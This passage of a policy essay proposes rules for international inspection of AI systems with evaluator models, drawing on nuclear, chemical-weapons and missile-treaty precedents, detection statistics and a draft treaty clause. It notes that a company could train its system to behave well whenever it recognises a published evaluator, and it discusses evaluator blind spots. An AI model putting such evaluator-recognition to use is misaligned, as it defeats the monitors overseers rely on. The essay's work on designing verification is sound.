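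A strict rule makes a breach easier to recognise, but governments still have to agree to act on it. Iran's agreement let it refuse anyone, while Iraq and Syria had no right to refuse anyone, yet all three kept people out. Iran broke no rule by objecting, so the IAEA's Board could only ask it to reconsider. Iraq plainly broke its obligations, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously within two weeks. Syria's breach was also plain, but governments disagreed about it and took no separate action.

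### Clearing evaluators in advance

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on instruments would suit evaluator models quite well. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's staff keep custody of the approved equipment, calibrate it and protect it against unauthorised alteration. The inspected state may check only that each item is the approved one. An AI inspectorate could keep a register of evaluators on the same principle. Each entry would name one exact version and give a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

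A state could get around a register by objecting to every update. New START, the last missile treaty between the United States and Russia, addressed a similar problem in its *Annex on Inspection Activities*. Each side listed the types of aircraft that would carry its inspectors, and a type counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. Later changes normally took effect after three months, and any disagreement went to the treaty's joint commission.

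Three months would be too long a wait for AI. If the inspectorate registers a new evaluator every six months, a three-month wait means that the newest one it can use is always between three and nine months old. With a ten-day wait, it is never much more than six months old.

A register also lets a violator practise against a listed AI evaluator in a way it can't against a human inspector. A company could run a published evaluator thousands of times and train its own system to behave well whenever it recognises that evaluator's style. Under START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors usually named the site only after they had landed. An inspectorate could similarly keep several evaluators on the register, name the one it has chosen only in the notice of inspection, and never publish its prompts.

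Default acceptance stops a state from blocking an evaluator by not replying. The IAEA's additional protocol and the chemical weapons rules both use it. The deadline for objecting should run from delivery of the notice, so that a state cannot postpone it by failing to acknowledge receipt.

A state can get round default acceptance with a standard letter that rejects every new entry. It can also accept an evaluator but withhold its import licence or network credentials, as Syria did with visas. An agreement should therefore treat a missing visa, licence or credential as a refusal, whatever reason the state gives.

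### Reasons and a cap

START allowed objections to short-notice inspectors only on listed grounds. For evaluator models, the list could have just two. The inspected state would have to show that a version of the model would leak or damage what it examines, or that it wrongly reports violations in the state's systems more often than in other systems.

The list of grounds for objection should not include competition between the evaluator's developer and the company under test. Nearly every developer of a strong model competes with every other, so American and Chinese laboratories could use this ground to object to all of each other's models. The real harm from a competitor is that it might learn secrets, which the ground about leaks already covers.

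START's list was weak because the inspected side judged its own accusations, so a government could invent an indictment. An accusation against a model is easier to check, because a panel can run the model and see whether it does what the state alleges.

If a state replies that its evidence is secret, the panel could avoid deciding whether to believe it by ordering a precaution that would make the alleged fault harmless, such as running the evaluator on an isolated machine inside the inspected state. Similarly, the IAEA's model agreement requires inspectors to be prepared to examine sensitive plant designs on the state's premises, so that the state need not send the papers to Vienna. If a state rejects the panel's precaution too, its objection probably has little to do with leaks.

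Under the chemical weapons annex, a state can also object that an inspector's question to plant staff is irrelevant, without rejecting the inspector. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing, and the team may record a refusal to answer in its report. Similarly, in an AI inspection that concerns power grids, a company could object to a prompt about a territorial dispute, and the evaluator model would stay in place.

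Negotiators will probably have to allow some objections without reasons, because governments are used to them. Capping these objections, as American arbitration usually does, would limit the harm to verification. The cap should apply to the number of evaluators rejected rather than the number of objection letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the IAEA's phrase "repeated refusal". All the companies on a state's territory should also share a single allowance, so that they cannot together reject every evaluator on the register, as several parties can together strike every arbitrator from a FINRA list.

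A state that is violating the agreement and can reject only one evaluator will reject the one it fears most. If that evaluator is far better than the rest, a single rejection is enough to undermine verification, so a cap on rejections works only if something else ensures a good replacement.

### Late objections and quick rulings

An AI agreement should copy the rule in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties that a state cannot remove an inspector after receiving notice of an inspection. It should also keep the evaluator named in the notice in place until the inspection ends, so that an objection sent the day before the notice cannot interrupt a long inspection.

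The ban should also apply after a finding. An honest company still needs a way to respond, and it could dispute particular grades while the evaluator stays in place. The additional protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), similarly bars the IAEA from drawing any conclusion about a question or inconsistency until it has given the state a chance to clarify it.

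Some faults only come to light during an inspection, so JAMS's exception for new information seems fair here. However, a dishonest state can present an old complaint as a new discovery.

A state gains less by rejecting inspectors if the dispute is settled quickly. The dates in the IAEA's 2023 report to its Board show that 60 days passed between Iran's letter removing the inspectors and Iran's reply to the Director General's protest, and the inspectors were kept out throughout that time. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, an expert keeps working while the Commission considers a company's complaint.

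An evaluator could also stay in use while a panel considers the objection, as long as the panel rules within days. If the complaint concerns bias, the inspectorate can keep the results sealed until the ruling and discard or regrade them if the panel upholds the complaint. If it concerns leaks, the evaluator would have to run on an isolated machine in the meantime, because a leak can't be undone.

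A state can stall the ruling by refusing to appoint arbitrators. To prevent this, the members could elect a standing roster of nine. For each dispute, the state and the inspectorate would each strike up to three names and rank the rest, which leaves at least three to form the panel. ICSID gives parties 15 days to return such a list, but if the whole ruling is due within ten days, the limit would need to be about two. If a seat were still empty, an outside body would fill it at its discretion, as under the ICC's rules.

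### What a weaker evaluator costs

If each of *n* independent tests has probability *p* of detecting a violation, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one test therefore detects it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an evaluator finds a violation 60 percent of the time, an inspectorate that runs three tests has a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, chance of detecting it. If the state has that evaluator removed and the replacement finds violations only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The inspectorate would then need eight tests to get back to 94 percent.

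Five more tests take little effort when a machine does the work, but they would not necessarily undo the harm of a state's refusal, because the tests are not independent. Each copy of a model has the same weights and so the same knowledge. Running it again changes the wording of its questions and some of the chance involved. If it does not recognise a certain kind of attack plan, it will probably miss it on the eighth attempt too, just as Kimi K3 failed every time on the Chrome flaws.

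Suppose the replacement has a 60 percent chance of finding each violation in half of all cases and no chance in the other half. Its average detection rate is still 30 percent, so a single round of tests cannot distinguish it from a model that has a 30 percent chance of finding each violation in every case.

| Tests | Original evaluator (60%) | Replacement (30%), independent tests | Replacement (30%), blind to half of violations |
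|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 47% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 50% |

More tests cannot raise the partly blind replacement above 50 percent. The original evaluator presumably has blind spots too, so its 94 percent is also too high.

Using several different models helps, though less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

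However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, which may be the more relevant figure for an inspection. It is somewhat inflated, since a few of 15 models will guess correctly. In a law exam, nobody can pick out the one correct model without knowing the answer, but an evaluator that gets a chat system to write a plan for attacking a power grid produces a plan that an engineer can read. An inspectorate should therefore follow up anything that any of its evaluators finds, even if the others find nothing.

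Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. On the questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. If a state rejects one strong evaluator and offers another, the replacement may have the same blind spots, and nobody can tell without testing.

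### Testing the substitute

The inspectorate can plant violations to measure how much detection ability it would lose by replacing a rejected evaluator. It takes a model with published weights, retrains copies to break the agreement in various hidden ways, and mixes them with copies that behave properly. The rejected evaluator and the proposed substitute then examine all the unlabeled copies.

The OPCW already applies a similar principle to laboratories, testing whether they can do the work regardless of where they are. Independent laboratories analyse its samples and must take part in proficiency tests to keep their designation, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student simulation of the UN.

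A test with 50 planted violations can reveal a large loss of skill. If the rejected evaluator finds 30 of them and the substitute finds 15, the gap is 30 percentage points, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine or ten. Small losses are much harder to measure, and distinguishing an evaluator that finds 60 percent of violations from one that finds 55 percent would take about 1,500 planted violations for each. A sensible rule would therefore allow small differences, for example by requiring the substitute to find at least nine tenths as many violations as the rejected evaluator.

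A rule that lets a substitute evaluator's detection rate be up to a tenth lower has a loophole if the inspectorate compares each substitute only with the evaluator it replaces. A state could reject one evaluator every year and lower the detection rate by a tenth each time. After five years, the evaluator in use would find only 59 percent (0.9⁵) as many violations as the first. The inspectorate should always compare substitutes with the best evaluator on the register.

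The inspectorate also has to count false alarms on the clean copies, because an evaluator that flags every system would find every planted violation. Both sides need this protection, since a state would have good reason to object again if it had to accept a substitute that flags clean systems.

The test's reliability depends on the planted cases. If they leak, the maker of a weak evaluator can train it to pass. The inspectorate's staff can also plant only the kinds of cheating they think of, so an evaluator gets no credit for being able to notice others. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages, and a score on planted cases will probably overstate how well an evaluator does against a company that is really trying to hide something.

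### A public finding of "unable to verify"

When a state's refusals prevent verification, the inspectorate should publish a finding that it cannot verify compliance, like the one the IAEA's Board can make, instead of issuing results that look normal. Otherwise, other governments could mistake a weak inspection for evidence of compliance.

The finding does not restore inspectors' access. The IAEA's Board made one about Iran in June 2025, yet on 19 November 2026 four Western governments told the Board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, Reuters reported. A state can get round this rule by accepting the embarrassment, and a violator is better off if inspectors report that they cannot verify compliance than if they find a breach.

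Two changes to the IAEA's practice would still help. First, the finding could follow automatically after a fixed number of days of obstruction, because a vote gives the state's friends a chance to delay. The Board waited more than a year after June 2025 before it reported Iran to the Security Council. Second, the finding should be public. Reuters learned of the agency's latest worries about the plant at Isfahan from a confidential report to member states.

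The finding should leave the state's other duties in place. According to *On-Site Inspections*, the American commentary on the test-ban treaty, a state that restricts access must still make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it has complied. Similarly, the IAEA's additional protocol requires a state that cannot provide access to some locations to try to satisfy the agency "through other means". A state that shuts out an evaluator model could, for example, let human inspectors question the company's engineers.

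### A model clause

The clause below combines these rules. The numbers are negotiable, and different inspections might need different ones.

1. The inspectorate keeps a register of evaluator models and notifies every party of each new version. The register includes evaluators from at least three developers in at least two countries. The inspectorate never uses a developer's model to examine that developer's own systems.
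2. A party accepts a new version unless it objects within 14 days of delivery of the notice.
3. An objection must concern one version and include evidence that this version would leak or damage what it examines, or that it wrongly accuses the party's systems more often than others. The version's country of origin is not a sufficient reason.
4. Each party may also reject one version a year without giving a reason. The companies on its territory share this one rejection.
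5. After notice of an inspection, a party may object to the evaluator named in it only on facts that it could not have known earlier. After a finding, it may dispute individual grades. The company under test keeps an unchanged copy of its system from the moment of notice.
6. A panel of three rules on each objection within ten days. Until then the evaluator works on an isolated machine, and the inspectorate keeps the results sealed.
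7. If the panel upholds an objection, the inspectorate stops using that version for that party. A rejection without a reason takes effect only when a substitute has found at least nine tenths as many planted violations as the best version on the register, with no more false alarms. If no substitute passes after the panel has upheld an objection, the inspectorate uses the best one left and reports how much weaker it is.
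8. If a party keeps out an evaluator that it has no right to refuse for a total of 15 days in any year, the inspectorate publishes a finding that it cannot verify that party's compliance. Withholding a licence, credentials or a connection counts as keeping the evaluator out. The finding needs no vote and ends when the evaluator has finished its work.

### Three objections under the clause

Suppose country C objects within 14 days to a newly registered evaluator, the strongest on the register. C's testers have found that the evaluator misclassifies polite refusals in C's language as violations. It wrongly flagged compliant systems in 12 of 100 conversations in that language and in two of 100 in English. The panel tests the evaluator on 100 new conversations, counts 11 false alarms and upholds the objection on the ninth day.

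The rejected version had found 30 of 50 planted violations, and the best substitute finds 28. C gets a fairer evaluator, and the chance of detection over three independent tests falls only from about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³) to 91 percent (1 − 0.44³). If an inspection had already begun, the inspectorate could have kept the conversations and had the substitute regrade them. The clause is harder on a poor country with nobody to run 200 test conversations, so the inspectorate should probably lend it testers.

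Country D is hiding a violation and wants time. On 1 March it receives notice of an inspection. On 2 March it objects, claiming that its intelligence service has just discovered hidden sabotage code in the evaluator, but it will not show the evidence. The evaluator starts work anyway on a machine with no outside connection. On 11 March the panel rejects the objection because this isolation already guards against the alleged fault, and the inspectorate opens the results.

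D then discovers that the evaluator's network licence has expired. The clause allows it 14 days of such delay a year before the finding appears, far less than the 108 days Syria took to answer the OPCW's first proposal in 2021. The company cannot lawfully use those 14 days to repair its system, because it had to keep an unchanged copy from 1 March. The clause does nothing to stop it from handing over a false copy.

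Country E announces in a single letter that it will accept no evaluator from country A, whose government has criticised it. Four of the eight versions on the register come from A, including the best two. Under the ordinary IAEA agreement, such a letter would exclude every inspector of one nationality. Under the clause, the letter has no effect because it doesn't name a specific version or give any evidence.

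E may use its one unexplained rejection against A's best version, which finds 30 of 50 planted violations. The runner-up, also from A, finds 28 and replaces it. If E could have excluded all four of A's versions and the best remaining model found only 15, three tests would have caught a violation at most 66 percent of the time. E might then object separately to each of A's other versions, with invented evidence each time. The panel can hear these objections together, and the evaluators keep working in the meantime.

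If E then disconnects them, the finding follows after 15 days. By then E has openly broken the agreement. By contrast, when Iran removed IAEA inspectors in 2023, the IAEA had to concede that its agreement with Iran formally permitted this.

### Objections to the clause

Governments may refuse to sign. The United States and China would have to let a panel overrule them on what software may enter their laboratories, and neither has agreed to anything close to that. Scher and Thiergart's proposals assume substantial political will among key decision-makers, and the clause needs at least as much. If negotiators had to make concessions, they could first raise the cap on unexplained rejections. Three a year would do little harm as long as each took effect only once an adequate substitute was available. Giving up the substitution test would do far more harm, because a violator could then use a single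 rejection to choose a weak evaluator.

A state may also sign and then ignore the panel. Courts enforce arbitration awards against companies, but no court can make a state connect an evaluator to a laboratory's computers. The clause can only create a dated public record of the refusal, and Iran shows that a government can withstand that for a long time. The consequences for the state depend on what other governments do. They could agree beforehand that a finding against the state releases them from some of their own obligations or restricts its access to advanced chips, though this would make the agreement even harder to sign.

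States may also object to the nationality of the panel's members or of the people who build the planted cases. A state that distrusts American evaluators may distrust a test that American engineers designed. A team from several countries could build the cases, but each additional government involved increases the risk of a leak. Still, a state would have to accept the roster only once every few years.

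The most serious difficulty is that the clause keeps an evaluator working during a dispute on the assumption that the isolated machine running it cannot leak anything in those ten days. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. Until better ones exist, an honest government could reasonably object that ten days is long enough to lose its most valuable secrets. They also note that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Here, inspectors from both sides might sit beside the machine in a locked room and destroy its disks afterwards, but this is slow and expensive and would limit the inspectorate to a few important inspections a year.
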